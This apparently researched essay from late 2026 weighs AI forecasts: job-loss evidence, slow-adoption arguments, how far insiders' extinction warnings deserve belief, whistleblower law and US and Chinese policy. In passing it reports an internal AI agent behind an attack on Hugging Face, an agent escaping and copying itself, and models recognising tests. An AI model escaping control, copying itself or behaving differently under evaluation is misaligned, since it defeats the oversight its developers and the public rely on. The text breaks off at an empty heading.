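AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled (HRD America, December 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Fortune, December 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Such attributions are not very reliable, since blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to overhiring. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend.

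Layoff figures may understate AI's effect on jobs, because an employer can shrink a department by not replacing people who leave. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) reports that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, mostly because employers hired fewer people. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers consider AI a possible cause, but the slowdown began in spring 2023, before AI could do much office work, so it probably has other causes as well.

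Young workers would suffer first from such a hiring freeze, and the evidence about them conflicts. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, Head Topics, November 2026).

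The Canadian result is a reason to read the other studies with caution. If hiring of young people falls in all kinds of jobs, a researcher who looks only at jobs exposed to AI will blame AI for the effects of a weak economy. The American and French studies reduce this problem by comparing exposed jobs with others. But exposed jobs also differ in other ways, such as how many people technology companies hired into them during the pandemic.

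### Five years to the end of office work

Mo Gawdat has forecast that intellectual jobs will go within five years. Yann LeCun rejects forecasts of this kind.

So far the data favour LeCun. For every 20 million intellectual jobs, Gawdat's forecast means losing 4 million a year for five years. The United States has well over 20 million white-collar jobs and has lost about 200,000 a year since April 2023, not all of them because of AI. Losses would have to rise at least twentyfold to match his forecast. This doesn't refute Gawdat, because his five years are not over and slow growth can become very fast. If the annual loss doubled every year, it would add up to about 12 million jobs over five years. That would be a social crisis, though most white-collar workers would still be employed.

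Amodei's forecast about half of entry-level white-collar jobs is easier to reconcile with the evidence, because it concerns the workers who do seem to be in trouble. But half is far more than any of the 2026 studies found.

An earlier forecast suggests that predictions like Gawdat's tend to go wrong by assuming that a machine that can do a job's tasks can take the job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than they did within five years. Narayanan's slides show radiology employment projected to grow for decades. He doubts that this is because radiologists have some skill that AI lacks. Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks, but Narayanan suspects that it is more than that. A hospital also needs somebody to take responsibility for a diagnosis, talk to other doctors and notice when the machine has examined the wrong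 patient.

Most forecasters expect even the technical milestone to take much longer. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a proven record of good predictions. These dates may be too late. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025. Employers could also stop hiring in one occupation before AI beats the best professionals in all of them.

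### Harm before release

Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption, and the incidents of 2026 showed that some harms do not. The internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face had no customers and had not reached any of the later stages in Narayanan and Kapoor's chain.

They could reply that connecting an agent to a network is already a kind of deployment, and that the defences they recommend, better isolation and monitoring, would have prevented the attack. Both points are reasonable. But if deployment begins inside the laboratory, the claim that risk arises at deployment no longer implies that society has decades to prepare, because the slow stages of adoption come later.

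Their argument about gradual trust has a similar gap. A company may well refuse to give important work to an agent that fails its early tests, as the paperclip robot's owner would, but in the Hugging Face case the early test was itself the dangerous event. The essay mentions an AI agent that escapes and copies itself, but treats this scenario as part of catastrophic misalignment, which it calls the most speculative of the risks it considers.

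### Attackers don't wait for approval

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute slow adoption mainly to the consequences of mistakes. A hospital that relies on a faulty system may injure a patient and lose a lawsuit, so it tests carefully and waits for others to go first. A criminal loses almost nothing when an attack fails, so an agent that breaks into only one computer in a hundred is still useful, because the criminal can try a thousand. Their theory therefore implies that attackers will adopt AI sooner than hospitals and courts.

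The critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes the related point that biological weapons could cause a catastrophe without autonomous AI or any transformation of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor would have the companies that sell genetic material screen orders. That may be the best place for a defence, but the screening has to be working before an attack.

Slow adoption can also make AI-enabled attacks more dangerous, because defenders need AI too, and many of them work in the hospitals, water companies and local governments that adopt new technology last. If attackers take six months to use a new capability and a water company takes five years, the company is exposed for four and a half years. This danger is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to promote the spread of AI among defenders. Their advice therefore depends on speeding up adoption in the places where they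 expect it to be slow.

"AI as Normal Technology" also excludes military AI from its analysis, because military AI involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. The paper's conclusions therefore do little to answer Amodei's fear of a dictator with an army of drones. Adoption may also be faster in an army, which can order its staff to use a system and whose mistakes often harm people on the other side.

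### Whether adoption will speed up

Scott Alexander replied to the essay in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The first of six theses he disputes is that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. The speed of adoption depends largely on whether AI will be more like a new kind of motor, which requires rebuilding the factory, or a new employee, who can use the building as it is. An agent that operates ordinary software through a screen and keyboard needs less rebuilding than an electric motor did. It can also do some of the rebuilding, such as writing programs that connect it to a company's records or drafting the manual for the people who work with it.

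Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the worst obstacles to adoption are not technical. American air traffic control still relies on equipment from the middle of the 20th century, even though better computers are available. More capable AI would not by itself change a licensing law or settle a dispute between a hospital and its insurers.

A second adoption may also be much faster than the first. A hospital that spends two years fitting AI into its work can later replace the model in a few weeks, because the staff, contracts and software are already in place. Something similar happened with ChatGPT's reasoning models, which hardly anyone chose for nearly a year. Then OpenAI released GPT-5 with a feature that selects a suitable model automatically, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. Users didn't have to learn anything or change their habits.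 Slow adoption in the 2020s is therefore a poor guide to how long society will have once AI is part of most workplaces.

*Lab vs. Life: What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?* examines the assumptions behind the essay's slow timeline. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. If it needs long practice in real workplaces, slow adoption will delay the technology as well as its effects. If companies can build it largely from computer experiments and their own agents' work, it could arrive while most of the economy is still learning to use today's models. The insiders usually assume companies can build it this way, and the work that AI companies have already handed to agents gives that assumption some support.

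### The right direction at the wrong speed

The philosopher Dan Williams shares many of these doubts about speed but draws a less reassuring conclusion. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three predictions: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than people, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each prediction includes a direction, a speed and a scale.

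Williams calls himself broadly sympathetic to "responsible" scepticism, and counts Narayanan, whom he has interviewed on his podcast, among its defenders. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever human brains do, but thinks it would take extraordinary evidence to support a claim as extraordinary as the largest and fastest transformation in history happening within a few years.

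He argues that even the best sceptical arguments affect only the speed and scale of change. They are reasons to expect that AI will improve itself more slowly, that its abilities will be more uneven, and that society will change more gradually than the believers expect, but not that AI will stop improving or have only small effects. He knows of no conclusive sceptical argument, so he thinks sceptics have to allow that the believers may be right about the speed too, and that this should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

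Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence fits this description well. Electricity took 40 years to transform factories, but it did transform them. If AI takes 30 years to do what Gawdat expects in five, today's schoolchildren will still spend most of their careers in the changed economy. As the critical reply notes, a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from every earlier one.

Whether slow adoption gives a government enough time depends on how long its own preparations take. Suppose it needs eight years to adapt its schools, benefits and courts, and an official sees an 80% chance that AI will transform the economy in 30 years and a 20% chance that it will do so in 10. If the government starts now, it will be ready in either case. If it waits five years for better evidence, it will be ready in year 13, which is early in the slow case but three years late in the fast one. So an official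 who thinks the insiders are probably wrong still has a good reason to start now.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust calculations like this because there is no record of similar events from which to derive the probabilities, and because estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions turn out to be false. In this example, both approaches support starting early. That is sensible at 5% as well as at 20%, provided the preparations are cheap or worth having anyway, as better benefits and more expert regulators might be.

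They disagree about measures that would help in one future and do damage in the other. A ban on downloadable frontier models might prevent a disaster if AI is about to become uncontrollable. If it is not, the ban would strengthen a few large companies and take useful tools away from defenders. Knowing the direction AI is heading is not enough to make that choice, which also depends on how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, and Williams doubts the claims about both.

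## How much weight an insider's word should carry

Public evidence alone cannot settle how fast AI will advance or how powerful it will become. Companies keep their strongest models to themselves, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative about the speed of the company's research. Outsiders must therefore decide how far to believe people who have seen more than they have, which philosophers call the problem of testimony. Someone who saw a car run a red light is a good witness to the colour of the light, but has no special authority on whether there will be a fatal crash at the junction within ten years.

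### What Coxon and Stewart Gloster could see

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, where he could observe things that few outsiders could. He could watch new models improve before the public knew they existed, and he saw how they behaved in tests. He told Axios that models that recognise a test were once science fiction and are now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also heard what his colleagues said in private.

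Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade is an inference that depends on how quickly future models improve, whether alignment research fails, how governments react, and whether an AI system could overpower humanity. In three years of working on pretraining, he learned a lot about how quickly models improve but very little about how governments would react. His fear that competition will lead companies to "skip steps in the oversight process" is also an inference, since he had not seen Anthropic do so. He did see attitudes that make it more plausible, including what sometimes felt to him like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped colleagues justify pressing on.

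Coxon's best-known sentence, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone this decade, combines an observation with an inference. He could observe their belief, and his Anthropic colleagues Hubinger, Marks and Benton broadly confirmed it, but that they are right is an inference. In *Two dire warnings*, Marcus (2026) finds Coxon's post a plausible first-hand account of dangerous thinking at two leading companies, but he disagrees about the timing and argues that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon.

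Camille Stewart Gloster, one of the five former insiders in Business Insider's interviews, saw the subject from a very different position. She led work on technology, supply chains and data security at the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, after several security posts at Google, according to Just Security's *Camille Stewart*. People in such jobs learn how long agencies take to agree on a rule or fix a known weakness, so her word should count for more than Coxon's on whether institutions adapt too slowly.

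Her word should count for less on the newest models. Her professional biography, *Camille Stewart Gloster*, lists her time in the White House as 2022–2024, before the agents behind the incidents of 2026 existed. She now runs a firm that advises clients on emerging technology and cybersecurity, so she may also gain when clients worry about those subjects.

### Money and influence

Yann LeCun advises people not to listen to CEOs because he thinks they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they ...". Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) also reports that LeCun has a stake too. After leaving Meta in late 2025, he founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to build AI around world models instead of language models. He gains if investors decide that language models are overrated. He applied his advice to himself at least on the labour market, where he told people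 to ignore Dario Amodei, other prominent AI figures "or me" and to ask economists.

Self-interest explains some statements better than others. An executive who predicts that AI will replace half of all junior analysts is also telling employers what they could save by buying it. Admitting that the company has no plan for controlling its future products is much less likely to attract customers. The admission could still help the company indirectly, because investors may take danger as a sign that the technology is powerful, and large companies can afford to follow safety rules that would ruin a small competitor.

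Hubinger's post drew this suspicion because of its timing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that the post came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and that people widely took it for either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. It would have been strange marketing, since it strengthened the case for banning what Anthropic is trying to build. By late November Anthropic was a public company worth about $1 trillion, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as losing allies who had helped create it.

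In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball makes a broader criticism that would apply even if nobody were lying. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Its leaders now seem to believe the myth themselves. He is dismayed that journalists took so little interest in where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and assumed that people who make the technology know best.

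The complaint about journalists is fair. Ball is less convincing when he says the industry imposed the story of human extinction on everyone else. He mentions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings years ago, and neither was selling AI. If someone benefits from a claim, that is a good reason to check it, but the claim may still be true.

Coxon's finances count in his favour. Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before they can keep any of their shares, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that he was willing to lose money for his views. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had generally worked there for years and had presumably collected their shares.

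Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, so he could profit if frightening talk raises the value of AI companies, or lose money if it leads to strict regulation. A public warning can also bring attention and a new career. Giving up shares is still good evidence that he is sincere, but people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, so it isn't evidence that he has estimated the danger correctly.

### Who joins, who leaves and who stays

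People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of AI company staff. A researcher who leaves because she is bored or thinks the danger is exaggerated rarely makes the news. Those who stay and say nothing are not necessarily content. Some may see no serious danger, while others may share Coxon's fear but need the salary or hope to do more good inside. The open letter of July 2026, signed by more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, is better evidence that concern is common, though it does not show how many colleagues read it and declined to sign.

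Selection also happens when people are hired. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher hostile to Coxon's views, argues that Coxon's alarm did not come from what he saw at work. He links Coxon to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people who regard advanced AI as a leading threat to humanity. Goertzel reports that Coxon was a fellow at a London "college of political technology" in 2021 and received a scholarship from a foundation close to the movement in 2022, before he worked on frontier models. The evidence for the scholarship is another organisation's reading of the foundation's filings, and Goertzel says the individual records no longer seem to be public.

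If Goertzel is right, Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence than it first appears. A person who expected disaster before joining, and still expects it three years later, may have learned little from the job. Geoffrey Hinton's case is stronger in this respect, because he had thought general AI was decades away and changed his mind. But a belief formed early can still be correct, and Goertzel describes Coxon's fear as heartfelt and his technical record as excellent.

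Colleagues also influence one another. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post article, describes how Amodei leads Anthropic through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that many people at frontier companies, especially Anthropic, are out of touch and work with "a religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. This is his and his friends' impression, and he insists that Coxon acted sincerely.

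Shared influences reduce the value of agreement. If *n* people are equally reliable and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, their average opinion is about as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. For 100 colleagues and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to two. Nobody has measured the correlation at Anthropic, but even a modest one makes a hundred worried colleagues much weaker evidence than a hundred people who reached the same view separately. This matters most for forecasts. When several employees report that their company has no plan for controlling superintelligence, they are describing something each can check for himself.

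### The "Right to Warn" letter

An insider who has seen something alarming may not be free to describe it. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, explained why in the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024. Six signed anonymously. Two of the named signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar, were later among Business Insider's five.

The signatories wrote that AI companies hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share it with governments. That leaves employees among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried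 the signatories was legal.

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to reveal the company's information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it reveals nothing. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the practice became public in May 2024, OpenAI dropped it and said it would not take anyone's vested shares.

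The letter asked companies to give up agreements that bar criticism over risk, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. Confidentiality agreements are still normal in the industry, and companies have legitimate secrets to protect, so a former employee can usually say that a company is reckless but not describe the unreleased model that convinced him. The public hears his conclusion without the evidence behind it, and has no reason to assume that evidence is strong just because some of it is secret.

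Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies even if the danger involves no breach of the law, which addresses the signatories' main complaint. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

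But the provision covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not posts on X. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It also covers former workers and contractors and, in limited circumstances such as an imminent danger to the public, people who go to the press. It does not protect someone who warns of a danger that the Act permits.

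### Staff, experts and the public

Surveys don't rely only on people who choose to speak. In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions. The table combines results from *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) and a Korean summary of their work, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

| Question | Anthropic staff | American adults |
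|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Think AI could handle 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of their working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% (workers) |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
| Economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers (median) | 17.1% | 5.4% |

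The two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do, so the staff's higher expectations do not seem to come from a more generous view of today's systems. Staff may be extrapolating from internal progress that the public has not seen, or from their own jobs. A programmer whose work now takes a quarter of the time has good reason to expect rapid change in programming, but a poor basis for predicting what will happen to nurses.

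Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected more unemployment in general, and that this connection was very similar for Anthropic's staff and other workers. So if Anthropic's employees have special knowledge, it is about what AI will be able to do, since they seem to reason about the consequences for society much as everyone else does.

A wider group of specialists is less excited. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The typical expert thought it 80% likely that AI will outperform top professionals this century. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, and they saw a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. About 58% of the experts expected AI's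 effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority may be true at AI companies, but expertise in general does not seem to make people gloomy.

Surveys show that many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously but don't think it likely. When AI Impacts repeated its 2022 survey in 2023, with 2,778 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. Hubinger's figure is therefore high, but not far out of line with other researchers' views.

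The same survey gives a reason to be wary of all such numbers. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance that machines could fully take over every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is largely made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. The 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

### What "above 10%" can mean

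Hubinger's figure of more than 10% expresses how strongly he believes that AI will cause human extinction within ten years. He thinks it is more likely than drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. An insurer who says that a house has a 1% chance of burning down in the next decade has records of many similar houses, which provide a base rate, the frequency of an event among comparable cases. No such records exist for human extinction by AI, so Hubinger's figure cannot be a frequency.

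A belief like this can still be more or less reasonable, and splitting it into parts makes it easier to judge. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that a company builds superintelligence within ten years, a 50% chance that nobody can control it by then, and a 50% chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence kills everyone. Multiplying these gives a 12.5% chance that all three happen. A sceptic who estimates 20%, 25% and 10% gets 0.5%. Hubinger has expertise on whether developers will be able to control such a system, but much less on whether an uncontrolled one would kill everyone, and nobody else has much expertise on that either.

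Events will do little to settle the disagreement. Forecasters can show that they are well calibrated only by making many predictions, and human extinction can happen only once, with nobody left to check the forecasts. If humanity is still here in ten years, the person who said 10% can reply that survival was always the likely outcome. Someone who began by giving the 10% and 0.5% estimates equal credence should then give the higher one about 47%, because it implied a 90% chance of survival and the lower one 99.5%.

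Other famous estimates are not directly comparable. Axios lists Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction, Elon Musk's 20%, and Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly", an outcome that many people could survive. It also quotes Paul Christiano, a former alignment chief at OpenAI who joined its board in September. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and he says most people could then die. His warning is more useful than a single overall probability because he identifies what would have to go wrong and what might prevent it.

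Axios suggests that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. To the public, it sounds like the risk of a plane crash, and nobody would board a plane with those odds. Few people would board one at 0.5% either, so the sceptic's estimate would also justify a good deal of caution if it were reliable, but it has no better base rate behind it than Hubinger's. Lambert thinks the chance of extinction is too low to be worth discussing, but he takes AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure seriously.

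### Forecasts that have come due

Some forecasts about AI can be checked against what happened. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that one aim was to see whether people who forecast the near future well also share a view of existential risk. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal score it achieved at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Both groups were badly surprised, though the specialists' estimate was almost four times as high.

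The specialists had no such advantage across a wider range of subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had answers, on topics that included climate and pandemics as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found specialists and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. Yet superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while specialists had put it at 3%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives for participants to share their best arguments, barely changed either group's views.

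Outside forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In spring 2026 the institute's panel predicted how long a software task AI models would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median answers were between 3 and 4 hours. METR had already published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

Kokotajlo has one of the best records on the other side. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a year-by-year scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. It described models that improve by writing out their reasoning, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping American restrictions on exports of AI chips. But he expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy only in 2025, and Meta's Cicero was already beating most human opponents in 2022. He also expected AI-driven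 propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into ideological territories, which has not happened on anything like that scale. Kokotajlo made this forecast, his most impressive, from public information before he joined OpenAI in 2022, so it is not evidence that insiders predict better.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, at first predicted faster progress than occurred. It predicted that agents would score 85% on a standard programming benchmark by the middle of 2025, when the best models scored roughly 75%. The group estimated that measurable progress that year was about two thirds as fast as in the scenario. According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland pushed back their forecasts for general AI during 2025, then brought them forward again in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right,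 by autumn AI was speeding up research there as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but these revisions also show how much a predicted date can move within a year. The dates for the scenario's most dramatic events, including superintelligence and the takeover, have not yet arrived, so only its less extraordinary predictions can be checked so far.

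Insiders have also predicted change too early. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By that autumn this had not happened across the software industry, though he said it had at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Like the staff in the survey, he seems to have judged his own workplace more accurately than others.

### From capability to catastrophe

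Lambert grants that many leading insiders were visionaries who bet on AI early and have been right "again and again" about what it would be able to do, but he denies that this makes their next forecast right. He thinks they overestimate recursive self-improvement because they neglect human bottlenecks and the unevenness of AI's skills.

Forecasting what AI will be able to do is also different from forecasting whether it will cause a catastrophe. A researcher who predicts the next model's scores finds out within months whether she was right and can correct her method, but nobody can practise predicting the end of civilisation this way. Scores tend to follow trends, whereas a catastrophe would depend on decisions by companies, armies and governments that are reacting to one another. When Hinton advised in 2016 that people stop training radiologists, for example, he was right that AI would become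 good at reading scans but wrong about what hospitals would do.

Insiders' success in predicting capability should still carry some weight. The sceptic in the example of the two estimates gave only a 20% chance of superintelligence within ten years. If insiders' record persuades her to raise this to 50%, her estimate of extinction rises from 0.5% to 1.25%. That is still only a tenth of the other person's estimate, because the record doesn't show whether people could control such a system or whether it would kill everyone. By the same reasoning, superforecasters who thought extinction unlikely mainly because they expected slow progress now have reason to reconsider.

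Marcus also objects that Coxon wrote too little in his resignation post about harms AI is already causing, a complaint Margaret Mitchell made about Hinton in 2023. The public's worries are also more immediate. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64% feared losing jobs to AI, the most common fear in every state, while 56% feared becoming mentally dependent on it.

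Coxon says little about these harms, which reflects where he worked but does not make his forecast less likely to be true. A pretraining researcher sees models before the public does but rarely meets graduates who cannot find work or women whose photographs strangers have turned into pornography. The people affected, and those who treat or represent them, are better witnesses to those harms, and no confidentiality agreement with an AI company stops them from describing what they have seen.

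## What policymakers accept, what they reject, and the case for slowing down

Officials who decline to act on the insiders' warnings have different reasons. Some think the danger is imaginary, some doubt that rules would reduce it, and some fear that a country that slows down alone will lose its lead. Evidence of AI agents attacking real companies might persuade officials who think the danger is imaginary, but it will do little to persuade those who accept the danger and fear China more.

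### Whether the danger is real

President Donald Trump's public position shifted considerably during the autumn of 2026. On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei called for slower development, Trump warned against slowing AI down but was not against some guardrails, according to Duster (2026), in *Trump warns against slowing down AI*. A day later he wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes him as saying the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He compared the fears to warnings about climate change, which he has also dismissed despite scientific evidence, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, agreed with him that there was too much alarm.

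The administration's actions were more cautious than these posts. It had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and in June Trump had signed an executive order on AI. In the same posts, he took credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with the view that there is nothing to fear.

By November Trump was conceding more. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". By then he disagreed with the insiders more about what the government should do than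 about whether AI is dangerous.

### Whether rules would reduce it

Trump prefers to let companies police themselves. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Amodei, Huang, Elon Musk and the heads of Google and Meta, among others. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Under the main terms, each company would set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of its own board read the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

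An auditor can find problems that a company has missed or ignored, such as an alarm that staff dismissed. But under the accord, the auditor's report goes to the company's directors, who can decide to do nothing. The political scientist David Karpf had raised this objection to a similar idea of Amodei's two weeks earlier. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish the bank.

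On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead and to protect and improve Americans' lives. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported that Trump had not said what powers it would have.

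Opinion in Congress ranges more widely. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, joined Trump's meeting with the executives. Senator Bernie Sanders, who took up Coxon's warning in September, wanted to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for new restrictions are building in Washington.

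A federal law could also weaken regulation. Some politicians want Congress to stop states from making their own AI rules, which is known as preemption. A weak federal law with broad preemption could leave Americans with less protection than California's SB 53 gives now. Amodei argues that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

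The companies' conduct gives some reason to doubt that they want binding rules. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accuses technology companies of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His main example, reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, is OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, answers that the company is writing a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents, which governments do not yet require.

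### Whether one country can afford to slow down

"We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "then nothing else matters." His objection does not depend on AI being safe. Trump makes a cruder version of the argument when he says that China is the only one happy about the campaign against AI.

China's public statements are more favourable to regulation than Trump's. *Enter the hoax buster* (Euronews, September 2026) reported that Europe and China were both calling for guardrails. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported that, after a summit that month, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

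Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

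None of this commits China to slowing down. A government can favour human control in principle and still build as fast as it can, as the American one does. But the talks show that both governments will discuss limits, and an incident channel could be useful even if they never agree on a slowdown. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing would need to learn quickly that it was an accident.

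### The race as a two-player game

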